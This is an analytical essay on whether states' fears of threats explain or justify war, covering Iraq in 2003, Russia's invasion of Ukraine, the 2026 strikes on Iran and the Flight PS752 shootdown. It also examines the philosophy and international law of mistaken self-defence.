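- In January 2003, President Bush said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, although the CIA had told the White House that the story was not credible. The supporting documents were forgeries, one of which bore the name of a minister who had left office eleven years earlier.
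- Officials said that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq suited only centrifuges for enriching uranium. Iraq had ordered 120,000, far too many for centrifuges but consistent with its artillery rockets.

The intelligence agencies shared responsibility for the errors about Iraq, though Kaufmann blames only the officials who picked intelligence for its political usefulness. The main intelligence estimate of October 2002 accepted the centrifuge theory over objections from the Energy and State Departments and wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgments about those weapons. But officials put much less emphasis on the 2002 estimate's judgment that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States with them unprovoked.

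Kaufmann also calls cooperation between Saddam and al-Qaeda implausible because Osama bin Laden despised secular rulers. Iraqi records have since complicated this argument. According to Helfont, Iraqi intelligence officers met bin Laden in 1995 with Saddam's approval, and they seem to have lost touch with him after he left Sudan for Afghanistan in 1996. The administration's claims were still false, because Iraq had no active links with al-Qaeda in 2001 and nothing to do with the September 11 attacks. But it was less far-fetched than critics thought that Saddam might work with such people.

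The tests give mixed results. The most revealing private record to come out is the leaked minutes of a British meeting in July 2002. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, back from Washington, told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The foreign secretary thought the case for war was thin, and that Iraq had less capability in weapons of mass destruction than Libya, North Korea or Iran. Yet British commanders also asked what would happen if Saddam used such weapons on the first day of a war. They apparently believed Iraq had them, even though some of those present doubted that the weapons were the reason for attacking.

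The Bush administration treated similar threats from Iraq and North Korea differently. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and within three months it had expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bush responded with diplomacy. But even a president who feared both countries equally would have found Iraq easier to attack, because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

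There is evidence on both sides about whether the push to remove Saddam began before September 11. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who later ran the Pentagon, had publicly urged his removal in 1998, and Kaufmann believes that top officials were set on it from early 2001. Leffler and Jervis reply that the new administration took no meaningful steps towards it before September 11. Condoleezza Rice, soon to be national security adviser, had written in 2000 that Saddam could not use weapons of mass destruction without bringing about his country's "national obliteration", and in 2001 Powell was confident of containing him. Iraq's weapons had not changed by 2002, so either officials saw the danger differently or they had become more willing to invoke it. Kenneth Pollack, an analyst outside the administration, defended containment in 1999 and called for an invasion in 2002. He was not in office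 promoting a policy of his own, which suggests that some of the change in mood was genuine.

Contrary evidence had no visible effect on the decision to invade Iraq. UN nuclear inspectors worked there almost unhindered from December 2002. By early March, two weeks before the invasion began, they had visited 141 sites and reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

The Bush administration probably believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. American troops went in with protective suits, and a government that knew there were no weapons would have expected to be humiliated when the search found none. But the administration also overstated the nuclear danger and Iraq's links with al-Qaeda after its own experts had raised doubts. Jervis's view fits both findings. He holds that officials felt threatened and then distorted their other estimates to win support for the war.

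It is still unclear whether the Bush administration would have invaded Iraq without the fear. Leffler says it would not have, but a review of his book, published on the history website Bunk, objects that he trusts the officials' descriptions of themselves too much. Scholars can read only a fraction of the American documents, and a record of when and why Bush decided to invade would help most to answer this.

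### Ukraine: which of Putin's beliefs?

The dispute over Ukraine is about what President Vladimir Putin believed. Mearsheimer argues that Russian leaders saw Ukraine's growing ties with NATO as a threat to Russia's survival, and that this explains the full-scale invasion of February 2022 whether or not NATO meant any harm. NATO had declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member. In December 2021 Russia demanded a written guarantee that it never would, and Western governments refused. Mearsheimer notes that Putin repeatedly cited this threat in public as his reason for invading. He thinks Putin meant it, because his own research found that leaders seldom lie to other governments.

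Goldgeier and Taylor (2025), in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War*, reply that Ukraine was not close to joining NATO when Putin decided on war in 2021, and that fear of NATO played no major part in the decision. They think the main cause was Putin's imperial belief that Ukraine belonged under Russian control. In their account, he acted after his other attempts to control it had failed, and his advisers' flawed process left him convinced that the Ukrainian government would fall easily. Kimberly Marten and Alex Hughes also reject Mearsheimer's account, pointing to Russia's conduct and Putin's beliefs about Ukraine.

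Neither side in this argument denies that Putin's perceptions drove the decision. They disagree about whether he acted on fear or on imperial beliefs. Mearsheimer's position is awkward because his theory holds that states cannot know one another's intentions, while his account of this war depends on knowing Putin's motive.

Private evidence suggests that Russia's objection to Ukraine joining NATO was sincere. In February 2008 William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, warned his government that Ukrainian membership was the brightest red line for the Russian elite as a whole, not only for Putin. The Russians he had spoken to included critics of the government, so this was not just an official line. But a sincere objection does not show that the motive was fear. If Putin wanted to control Ukraine, he would also sincerely object to its joining an alliance that would protect it from him.

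Putin's public statements do not separate the two motives either, because he has stated both. He complained about NATO in the speech announcing the invasion, and in July 2021 he had published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people.

The closest comparable threat to Russia was Finland's entry into NATO in April 2023, which roughly doubled the length of the alliance's land border with Russia. Putin had said in 2022 that Finnish and Swedish membership posed no direct threat, though he warned against putting military infrastructure there, and Russia moved many of its troops from the Finnish border to fight in Ukraine. A government that expected NATO to invade would have been unlikely to do that. Mearsheimer's defenders can answer that Ukraine matters more to Russia's defence because of its size and Black Sea coast, and that by then Russia had few troops to spare.

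The timing supports Goldgeier and Taylor if Putin feared Ukraine's formal NATO membership, which had made little progress since 2008. It supports them less clearly if he feared the Western weapons and training that had been strengthening Ukraine's army for years. A government that expects a rival to grow stronger may attack before it does, and their evidence that membership was far off does not by itself rule out that motive.

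In March 2022, early in the war, Ukrainian negotiators offered to give up joining NATO in return for security guarantees from other states. The talks broke down, partly over those guarantees and the size of Ukraine's army. That September, Russia declared that it had annexed four more Ukrainian regions. A government that wanted only to keep Ukraine out of NATO did not need to annex them. However, war aims tend to grow once fighting starts, and a government may want land as a buffer.

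On balance, the evidence suggests that Putin's hostility to NATO's presence in Ukraine was genuine, but that fear of an attack on Russia is not enough to explain the invasion. His wish to control Ukraine better explains the annexations and Russia's calm response when Finland joined NATO. We do not have the Kremlin's own records, and Mearsheimer's claim has not been cleanly tested. Western governments never offered the guarantee that Russia demanded in 2021, so we do not know whether it would have stopped the invasion.

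### Iran and the "imminent" threat

Putin could cite a public NATO declaration, but the American government has not published its main evidence for the attack on Iran. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel bombed Iran during negotiations over its nuclear programme, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump said the war was necessary to eliminate "imminent threats". He said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme, which American aircraft had bombed in June 2025, and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States.

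Reporters questioned this the same day. Dunlop (2026), in *Questions cloud Trump's case for war against Iran*, noted that the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 2025 that Iran had no intercontinental missiles and might take until 2035 to build 60. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating the talks, had said the day before the attack that Iran had agreed to stop stockpiling the nuclear material needed for a bomb.

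On 18 March, Senator Jon Ossoff questioned Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, at the Senate Intelligence Committee (*Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*, from Ossoff's office). She had stated in written testimony that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it, and she confirmed that this was the intelligence agencies' assessment. Ossoff then asked whether the agencies had judged that there was an "imminent nuclear threat", as the White House had claimed on 1 March. She answered that they had judged that Iran still intended to rebuild, and that only the president could determine what was imminent.

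Gabbard left parts of her written testimony out of her spoken statement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She said she was short of time, but Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, accused her of omitting the parts that contradicted the president.

The administration's best evidence came from other officials. Peterson (2026) reports in *Gabbard questioned on whether Iran posed 'imminent nuclear threat'* that the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told senators that Iran had "posed an immediate threat" and had not given up its nuclear ambitions. But he also said that Iran had been unable to enrich uranium to 60%, the highest level it had reached, since the 2025 strikes. The day before, Joe Kent, the administration's top counterterrorism official, had resigned over the war, arguing that Iran posed no imminent threat.

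The White House also claimed that Iran was about to attack. *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats* (Jacobson, 2026) quotes the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, as saying Trump had "strong and compelling evidence" that Iran would strike first, but some reports said US intelligence showed no planned Iranian first strike. The two claims of imminence need separate evidence, because Iran could have been years from a bomb and still have been planning to fire missiles at American bases the next day.

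Little is publicly known about what Trump heard in private. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gabbard warned him before the war that killing Khamenei might bring in a more radical government that was keener on nuclear weapons, and that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz to oil shipping and attack American forces and allies. Vice President JD Vance reportedly argued for more negotiation. These warnings about the consequences of war do not show that Trump disbelieved in the threat from Iran, since a frightened president might also accept serious risks.

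The arguments that reportedly persuaded Trump are more telling, because they concern opportunity more than danger. According to the same report, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told him that an attack was a rare chance to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme and would improve his legacy as a peacemaker. *Missing Intelligence* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the CIA had located Khamenei shortly before the attack and that this was decisive in the choice to strike at once. Trump also called on Iranians to overthrow their government, which stopping an imminent attack would not require.

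The timing also fits an attack on a vulnerable enemy better than a response to a growing danger. By the agencies' own account, Iran did not resume enrichment between the bombing of June 2025 and February 2026. It had become weaker, and its government had just killed thousands of protesters. A defender of the war could argue that Iran's weakness was the reason to attack, because it would be harder to stop once it had recovered. But that is an argument for preventive war against a later threat, and it contradicts the claim that the threat was imminent.

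Comparing how a state responds to similar threats is a less useful test of whether its fear is real. North Korea already has nuclear weapons and has tested missiles with intercontinental range. The United States has not attacked it, but those weapons are a good reason not to. A president who sincerely worries about nuclear proliferation might well attack only states that do not have the bomb yet.

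Trump seems to have discounted contrary evidence. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026) argues that the agencies gave suitable warnings and that Trump preferred the advisers who made war sound easy. It cites reports that Ratcliffe called Netanyahu's plan for regime change "farcical". If so, Trump misjudged how the war would go, not what Iran intended, and he could have made that mistake whether he really feared Iran or was using the threat as a pretext.

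The public evidence counts heavily against the claim of an imminent nuclear threat, but it doesn't show that Trump had no fear of Iran, which had been hostile to the United States for decades. The claim that Iran was about to strike first cannot be tested without the intelligence that Leavitt referred to. In the hearing broadcast on CNN's *Inside Politics* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly complained that senators could not find out whether officials had briefed the president on particular subjects. Just Security proposes that whenever a president uses force, Congress should receive a record of what the agencies had assessed beforehand, how confident they were and who disagreed. Israel's reasons need separate study. Gabbard told the House committee that American and Israeli war aims differed, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026), and Israel is within range of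 Iranian missiles that cannot reach the United States.

### Who decides what is imminent

Gabbard's answer to Ossoff implies that a threat is imminent whenever the president decides it is, which removes the difference between perceived and actual threat. The president could never be wrong about whether a threat was imminent, and calling it imminent would tell us only what he had decided. Intelligence specialists disagreed with her. Stephen Marrin, who directs a university programme in intelligence analysis, told Jacobson that judging how great and how imminent a threat is was squarely part of the agencies' job.

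Douglas Feith (2026), a senior Pentagon official during the invasion of Iraq, thinks that both Gabbard and her questioners missed the point. In *"Imminence" Is the Wrong Standard for Iran*, he argues that nobody can say exactly when the attack on Pearl Harbor became imminent, and that a president should ask whether a threat poses an unacceptable risk that only war can reduce, rather than whether it is imminent. When Kennedy confronted the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba in 1962, he did not wait until they were ready to launch. On this view, deciding how much risk to accept is a political judgment for the president.

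Feith is right that imminence is vague and that analysts should not decide how much danger a country will accept, but his standard still depends on facts. Suppose a president will accept no more than a 5% chance that Iran builds a bomb within two years. That limit gives him no reason to attack if the agencies estimate the chance at 2%, but it does if they estimate it at 10% and nothing short of war would work. The president can set the limit, but the estimate can still be wrong. In 1962 Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, so the argument was mostly about what to do. In 2026 the White House made a factual claim about an imminent nuclear threat, and a better standard for going to war does not make that claim true. Whether international law requires imminence is a separate question.

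### How the war changed the threat

Whatever Trump believed, the war has changed the danger that Iran poses. In *A security dilemma made worse*, Kelanic (2026) argues that Washington mistook a weak and frightened state for an aggressor. The paper was published in August by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad. In Kelanic's view, Iran built missiles and backed armed groups abroad because it could not match American and Israeli forces. Iran spent about $8 billion on defence in 2024, compared with Israel's $33.7 billion and America's $968 billion.

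Kelanic's best evidence on Iran's intentions is that it did not enrich uranium to the 90% that weapons require. It enriched in three steps, from natural uranium to 5%, then 20%, then 60%. International inspectors visited its nuclear sites 493 times in 2024. In March 2025 American intelligence judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Kelanic reads Iran's conduct as both a deliberate signal of restraint and a way to gain leverage in negotiations.

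The same facts can look more alarming. Power reactors generally need uranium enriched to only about 5%, and enriching it to 60% completes most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Iran could have stopped at 60% out of restraint or because it wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly later. Like Jervis's golf ball and basketball, the two possibilities look much alike from outside. Kelanic herself accepts that Iranian officials who hoped to deter an attack by staying close to a bomb miscalculated, because doing so helped provoke the attack.

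The effects of the war are easier to judge. Kelanic cites US intelligence that the 2026 strikes did little new damage to the nuclear programme because the 2025 strikes had already wrecked it, which is further evidence against the claim that the nuclear threat was imminent. About 70% of Iran's missiles and launchers survived, and Iran learned that it could choke off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Khamenei had forbidden nuclear weapons on religious grounds, but American intelligence suggests that his son and successor, Mojtaba, is more open to building them. If so, the war has created more reason to fear an Iranian bomb. Whether this is a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on Iran's long-term intentions before the war, which are the hardest part of Kelanic's case to prove.

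In June the two governments signed a memorandum to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks, but it collapsed within weeks. Qatari mediators made no breakthrough in the autumn, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026). In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and the United States was still blockading Iranian ports. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said, "There is no trust," and complained that the Americans had started a war or broken an agreement every time Iran negotiated with them, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

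Iranian leaders also have reasons to exaggerate, since a claim of betrayal may win them better terms. But their fear of another attack is easier to believe than most threats that governments claim to face. The United States bombed Iran during negotiations in June 2025 and again in February 2026, so the record alone would lead an Iranian government to expect it to happen again. Better information will not remove an accurate fear, so American negotiators would have to change what Iran has reason to expect.

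## Whether a mistaken threat can justify force

If Iran struck first because it feared another American attack, the fear would explain the decision but might not justify it. Whether it did would depend on whether justified force requires an actual threat or only a sincere or reasonable belief that one exists.

### What the law asks of a defender

Suppose a man points a convincing toy gun at you and says he is going to shoot, and you kill him. In most American states you have a defence if you reasonably believed your life was in danger. Under English criminal law the belief need only be honest, although a jury may doubt that anyone honestly held an absurd one. Some other European countries grant a right of self-defence only against a real attack. Steinhoff gives Denmark, Germany, Liechtenstein and Sweden as examples in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*. In those countries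 you would have had no right to shoot, but a court could still excuse you.

A *justification* makes an act permissible. An *excuse* leaves the act wrong, but the person who did it is not to blame, or is less to blame. Either may keep you out of prison, but the difference affects what other people may do. A passer-by who knows that the man's gun is a toy apparently has no business stopping you from shooting him if you would be justified, but she may step in to save his life if you would only have an excuse.

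### Facts, evidence or belief

Philosophers give three main answers to what makes self-defence permissible. It may depend on the facts, on the defender's evidence, or simply on what the defender believes.

| Case | Depends on the facts | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man aims a loaded gun at you | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| A man aims a convincing toy gun at you | Not permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
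| You panic and, for no good reason, take a phone for a gun | Not permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |

Someone who holds a fact-based view can say that killing the man with the toy was wrong but that nobody should blame you for it.

In *Self-Defense and Culpability* (2005), the philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses two cases that suggest opposite answers. In the first, someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at your head and starts to squeeze the trigger. You kill her, and the chamber turns out to have been empty. Most people think you were justified. In the second, you reasonably believe that a woman is about to shoot you, but she is an actor in a play and her gun is unloaded. McMahan finds it hard to believe that killing her could be justified, since she is innocent and threatens nobody.

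The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan attributes the difference to what the other person has done. On her view, you gain the right to defend yourself only if the other person is in fact culpable. Once you have that right, your own beliefs determine how much force is necessary, even if they are mistaken. The woman with the revolver created the danger of a mistake, so she bears the consequences. The actor did nothing wrong, so your mistake about her can excuse your use of force but not justify it.

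McMahan objects with a variant of the revolver case. A villain has convinced the woman that she is taking part in a psychology experiment, that the gun holds a blank and that you are only pretending to be terrified. He has convinced you that she is a psychopath who forces people to play Russian roulette. Everything looks to you exactly as it did in the original case, so the law can hardly permit you to shoot in one case but not in the other. Yet on Ferzan's view you are justified only in the original case, because the woman in the variant is not culpable.

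### Frowe on advice that a defender can use

Helen Frowe argued in *A Practical Account of Self-Defence* (2009) that an account of permissible defence must be able to guide people while they are deciding what to do. A fact-based rule gives different instructions in situations that the defender cannot tell apart. Under such a rule, someone facing an armed stranger would have to know whether the gun was loaded before knowing whether he was allowed to shoot. Frowe concluded that permission must depend on what the defender reasonably believes.

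Frowe held that whether someone is *liable* to attack still depends on the facts. An innocent person who only appears to be an attacker has done nothing to lose his right to life, so he is not liable, and force against him still goes against his rights. On her view, a defender could therefore be permitted to kill someone who was not liable to be killed.

Steinhoff replies that fact-based instructions guide people well. A recipe calls for three cups of flour, not three cups of what you believe to be flour, and cooks can follow it even though a prankster might have filled the jar with something else. A defender told "you may shoot a deadly attacker" will do the same as one told "you may shoot someone who appears to be a deadly attacker", because both must judge by appearances. Third parties can also use the fact-based rule to determine whom to protect.

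Steinhoff's reply works against the claim that fact-based rules are useless, but it does not defeat all of Frowe's argument. We readily say that a cook who was tricked about the flour failed to follow the recipe. It is odder to say that a defender should have acted differently when nothing she could have known gave her reason to. Frowe seems to have changed her mind, however. According to August Olsen and two colleagues, her 2014 book treats killing a wholly innocent apparent attacker as wrong but blameless.

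She had also argued that self-defence is a special case because it leaves no time to investigate. Steinhoff replies that a defender who waits too long may die, but one who acts too soon may kill an innocent person, and that this second risk is a reason to raise the standard of evidence rather than lower it.

### How a permitted act can still wrong someone

An act can be permissible and still wrong the person it harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Many philosophers think diverting it is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm. The man on the side track still had a right not to be killed, which is why many people think his family should receive compensation.

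Both sides may also be permitted to use force when a defender makes a mistake. A homeowner hears on the news that a murderer has escaped from a nearby prison. The murderer's identical twin, who doesn't know about the escape, has car trouble near her house and rings the bell to ask for a phone. She takes him for his brother and aims her shotgun. On her evidence, she is permitted to shoot. But the twin hasn't done anything to lose his right to life, and if he were armed, most philosophers would say he could defend himself against her.

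She may act on the information she has, but he keeps his right even if she was misinformed, because that right concerns what she owes him. Philosophers who prefer a fact-based view of permission say instead that she acted wrongly but without blame. They mostly agree, though, that he may resist and that she owes him something afterwards.

Some go further and hold that the homeowner loses her own right not to be killed, because she knowingly took a gamble that turned out badly. This is harder to accept if she thinks the man at the door is a child-killer and her child is in the house. Given her evidence, she must act, so she apparently could not decline the gamble, as gamblers usually can.

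### Bolinger on reasonable mistakes

Not every mistaken use of defensive force seems to wrong its victim. Bolinger (2020) compares two cases in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*. In the first, a man follows a woman named Dahlia at night, stops when she stops, and rushes at her in an alley. He only wants to scare her, but she tasers him. In the second, an extremely reliable source tells a dignitary that a man is an assassin who will kill her unless she disables him first. The source is wrong, and she tasers the man as he comes to shake her hand.

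The dignitary may well have had stronger evidence than Dahlia. But most people think the dignitary wronged the man who wanted to shake hands, while Dahlia did not wrong the man in the alley. So the strength of the defender's evidence can't explain the difference between the two cases.

Bolinger's explanation starts from how people share risk. Suppose a town sees 100 frightening encounters a year, 20 of which are real attacks. Defenders who always strike first suffer no attacks but hurt 80 innocent people, while those who always wait to be sure hurt nobody but suffer 20 attacks. If people are left to choose for themselves, those who care least about others' rights will be the safest, which gives everyone a reason to care less. Nervous defenders also suspect some groups more than others, so those groups bear most of the mistaken violence.

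A fairer arrangement needs a shared social norm that marks certain conduct as a signal of aggression. Defenders can see whether someone has given the signal, and everyone else can avoid giving it. A person who points a realistic gun at a stranger, or charges at her in an alley, has ignored a norm that protects everyone, and he has no complaint if she responds as the norm allows. In Bolinger's view, her mistaken use of force then violates no right and is permissible, not merely excused. The man who held out his hand gave no signal and could not have known that he needed to act differently.

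Bolinger also describes a woman at a cash machine who sees a Black man run in from the rain and reach into his coat. She knows that robberies are common there, mistakes his wallet for a gun and tasers him. If only probabilities mattered, local crime statistics about men of his race could help justify her action. Under a norm based on avoidable conduct, they could not, because he cannot choose his race and has only come in from the rain and reached for his wallet.

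### What laypeople think

Philosophers on both sides have appealed to what most people believe about such cases. Olsen, García Olier and Willemsen (2025), in *The Folk Ethics of Self-Defense*, tested this in three preregistered experiments. English speakers in Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand read about a man who points a gun at another man, makes clear that he is going to kill him, and dies when the other man defends himself. The gun is loaded in one version and unloaded in the other.

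Participants rated the killing from 1 (clearly impermissible) to 9 (clearly permissible), so that 5 is neutral.

| Experiment | Participants | Average rating if the gun was loaded | Average rating if it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract case, each person reads one version | 202 | 7.73 | 7.28 |
| Three detailed stories, each person reads one version | 331 | 7.64 | 7.43 |
| The same stories, each person reads both versions | 350 | 8.07 | 7.46 |

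Ratings for the unloaded gun were far above 5 in all three experiments, but they should have been below 5 if most people shared the fact-based view. Whether the threat was real still made some difference. The gap between the two versions was small but statistically significant in the first experiment, not significant in the second, and clearest in the third, when people could compare them side by side. Olsen and colleagues suggest that people may see permissibility as a matter of degree, so that killing a real attacker is more clearly permissible than killing an apparent one.

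A defender of the fact-based view might object that participants confused "permissible" with "not to blame". But the experiments asked about blame separately, and in a pilot study people seemed to distinguish the two questions.

The results are narrower than they first appear. In every scenario, the dead man had pointed a gun and announced that he would kill, so he resembles the woman with the revolver more than the innocent twin. His killer's belief was always reasonable, so the experiments can't distinguish an evidence-based view from a belief-based one. The experiments also excluded Americans, because of their country's permissive gun laws and polarised views on self-defence. They didn't test what people would say about a defender who shot an innocent jogger after mistaking him for a violent stalker. That case matters more for war, in which most of the dead have not threatened anyone personally.

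### The International Court of Justice and Iran's oil platforms

International law lets a state use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence if it has suffered an armed attack or, according to many lawyers, if one is imminent. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2003) had to decide who judges whether force is necessary.

The case arose from the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, in Kuwaiti waters, and the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and injured ten sailors. The navy attacked more platforms four days later. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty that allowed either country to take measures necessary to protect its essential security interests. The United States argued that it had considered the attacks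 necessary in good faith, and that the Court should allow it "a measure of discretion".

The Court refused, holding that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". It had already said seventeen years earlier, in a case brought by Nicaragua, that necessity was not purely a matter for a state's own judgment.

The Court also put the burden of proof on the United States. The mines found near the damaged warship had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines, but Iraq was laying mines too, and the Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". An American commander might reasonably have blamed Iran on that evidence, but the Court required stronger proof. It also found the attacks on the platforms unnecessary as a response to either incident.

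Yet *Oil Platforms* doesn't settle what happens when a state makes a reasonable mistake. The passage about discretion concerns whether force was necessary, and the American lawyers argued that Iran had attacked, not that the United States had made an honest mistake. The Court also rejected Iran's claim, because the American attacks had not interfered with trade between the two countries in the way the treaty prohibited. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, agree with the objective standard but note that several judges thought the Court should not have included its finding on self-defence in the formal ruling.

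The Court still considered evidence of what Washington thought. It noted that the United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that Washington had not thought it necessary to attack them. Under an objective test, a government's beliefs can be evidence about the facts, but they do not replace them.

### Whether motives matter

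The international lawyer James Green takes the objective approach further. He thinks a government's state of mind should not affect whether its use of force is lawful. In *Self-Defence*, he argues that a state acts lawfully if it has suffered a grave armed attack, has no reasonable alternative to force and uses no more force than it needs to meet the attack. Governments apply these tests to themselves first, but outsiders can check the results afterwards because the tests concern what the attacker and defender did.

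He is arguing against a long tradition. Many lawyers distinguish self-defence from armed reprisal, which is illegal, by asking whether the state meant to protect itself or to punish. Derek Bowett, for instance, read the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment on the German invasion of Norway as adding a requirement of good faith. The tribunal had rejected Germany's claim of self-defence partly because Germany had not planned the invasion to forestall an imminent Allied landing.

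Green also objects to suggestions in the ICJ's decisions that the attacker's intention matters. In *Oil Platforms*, for example, the Court observed that nobody had shown that Iran laid its mines to hit American ships in particular. A state whose ship has just struck a mine can't easily find out whom the mine was meant for.

Pretexts matter less under Green's approach than they do in explaining a war. An officer who shoots a gunman because of an old quarrel has a bad motive, but if the gunman was about to fire, the shot was still necessary. On this view, we need not settle whether President Bush sincerely feared Iraq in 2003 to judge whether the invasion met the legal test for self-defence. If there was no attack to answer, sincere fear would not have made the invasion lawful self-defence. In 2026, the American Director of National Intelligence said of Iran that only the president can determine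 what is imminent. That position fits a belief-based rule and conflicts with Green's.

He admits that his tests are still open to argument. Two honest observers can disagree about whether diplomacy had failed, but they can both examine the diplomacy, unlike a leader's private thoughts.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, five days after an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for the United States to retaliate. It moved air-defence units close to Tehran's international airport but left the airport open. Less than two minutes after a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, took off, an Iranian unit misidentified it as a hostile target, reportedly an incoming missile. The unit could not reach its command centre and shot the aircraft down, killing all 176 people on board.

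Sen and Ahmad (2021), in *The Downing of Flight PS752*, set out three possible rules. Any honest mistake might clear the state, the mistake might also have to be reasonable, or no mistake might be enough. They find that past practice is mixed. In 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank, having taken them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission found the firing unjustifiable, although in Sen and Ahmad's reading it did not find the Russian commander negligent. In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking it for a military aircraft. The United States called this a reasonable mistake made in self-defence, but international investigators did not say whether it was. It later paid the families compensation without accepting legal liability.

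Sen and Ahmad favour the strictest rule. A family that has lost someone could rarely prove that a foreign military did not honestly believe what it says it believed. Iran, for example, first blamed a mechanical fault, and a United Nations expert later found that it had not investigated effectively or independently.

Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, reached a similar verdict on Iran under a more lenient standard. According to Hathaway and Khan's *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), he thinks the laws of war appear to excuse honest mistakes only when they are also reasonable. His example of an unreasonable mistake is the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which the crew relied on an outdated map. He applied the same distinction to Iran and concluded that its error, even if honest, was unreasonable, so Iran was responsible for violating the passengers' human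 rights.

Sen and Ahmad disagree with him about human rights law, under which they think an honest mistake would be enough to clear Iran. They rely on *McCann v. United Kingdom*, which gives them little support. British soldiers in Gibraltar had killed three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, because they believed the three were about to set off a car bomb. The three were unarmed and had no detonator. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly held this belief for good reasons. But it ruled, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, because the authorities had planned the operation without allowing for the chance that their intelligence was wrong.

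The same division applies to PS752. The missile crew had very little time and were in a similar position to a police officer facing a toy gun. The officials who put missiles beside an open airport were under much less pressure and could have closed the airport.

### Does the individual rule carry over to states?

The reasonable-belief rule is lenient because a defender often has seconds to act. Governments that start wars have usually had weeks or months to assess the threat. They also have intelligence services and diplomats, and can sometimes send inspectors, so their beliefs should have to meet a higher standard to count as reasonable.

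An example with invented numbers shows the value of checking a threat before attacking. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its neighbour is preparing an attack that would kill 50,000 people. Attacking first would kill 20,000 whether or not the threat is real. Doing nothing would lead to 25,000 expected deaths, so an immediate attack looks like the better choice. But suppose that inspectors could determine whether the threat is real with 90% accuracy, and that waiting for them would raise the death toll from attacking to 22,000. If the government then attacked only when the inspectors reported a threat, expected deaths would fall to 13,500, made up of 9,900 from attacks on a real threat, 2,500 from a real threat that the inspectors missed and 1,100 from attacks over a false alarm. A government that attacked without waiting would therefore have acted unreasonably, even if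 attacking was the better choice on the evidence it had, because it could have obtained better evidence first.

States also have more opportunity to shape the evidence used to judge them. A householder who shoots a stranger must usually explain himself to a court he does not control, whereas a government can classify the intelligence that contradicts it and publish the part that helps, as American officials did before the invasion of Iraq. Under a rule of honest belief, a dishonest government would be safest if it left no record of its doubts.

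Most people who die in a mistaken war are in the position of the innocent twin. Even if a ruler deliberately appears dangerous, like the man with the toy gun, his conscripts and the families who live near his missile sites gave no signal of their own. Bolinger's argument might explain why such a ruler could not complain about an attack, but it does not explain why the conscripts and families couldn't. Much of the evidence governments act on also looks more like the dignitary's tip about an assassin than like a man rushing at someone in an alley.

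If the people near a missile site have kept their rights, an attack that kills them has to be defended differently, by showing that it prevents a much greater harm. This is hard to show when the threat is uncertain. Suppose a strike would kill 1,000 people and prevent an attack that would kill 10,000, but there is only a 5% chance that the attack is coming. The strike would save 500 lives on average and kill 1,000 people. Even if the chance were 20%, it would save on average only twice as many people as it killed, and many philosophers require a higher ratio.

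Permitting force based on evidence would create another difficulty between states. If a reasonable mistake made an attack lawful, the country under attack would apparently have no right to resist, since international lawyers generally hold that there is no self-defence against lawful self-defence. Its allies would not know whether they could help. An objective rule avoids this by letting the attacked country defend itself however good the attacker's reasons looked, just as the twin may.

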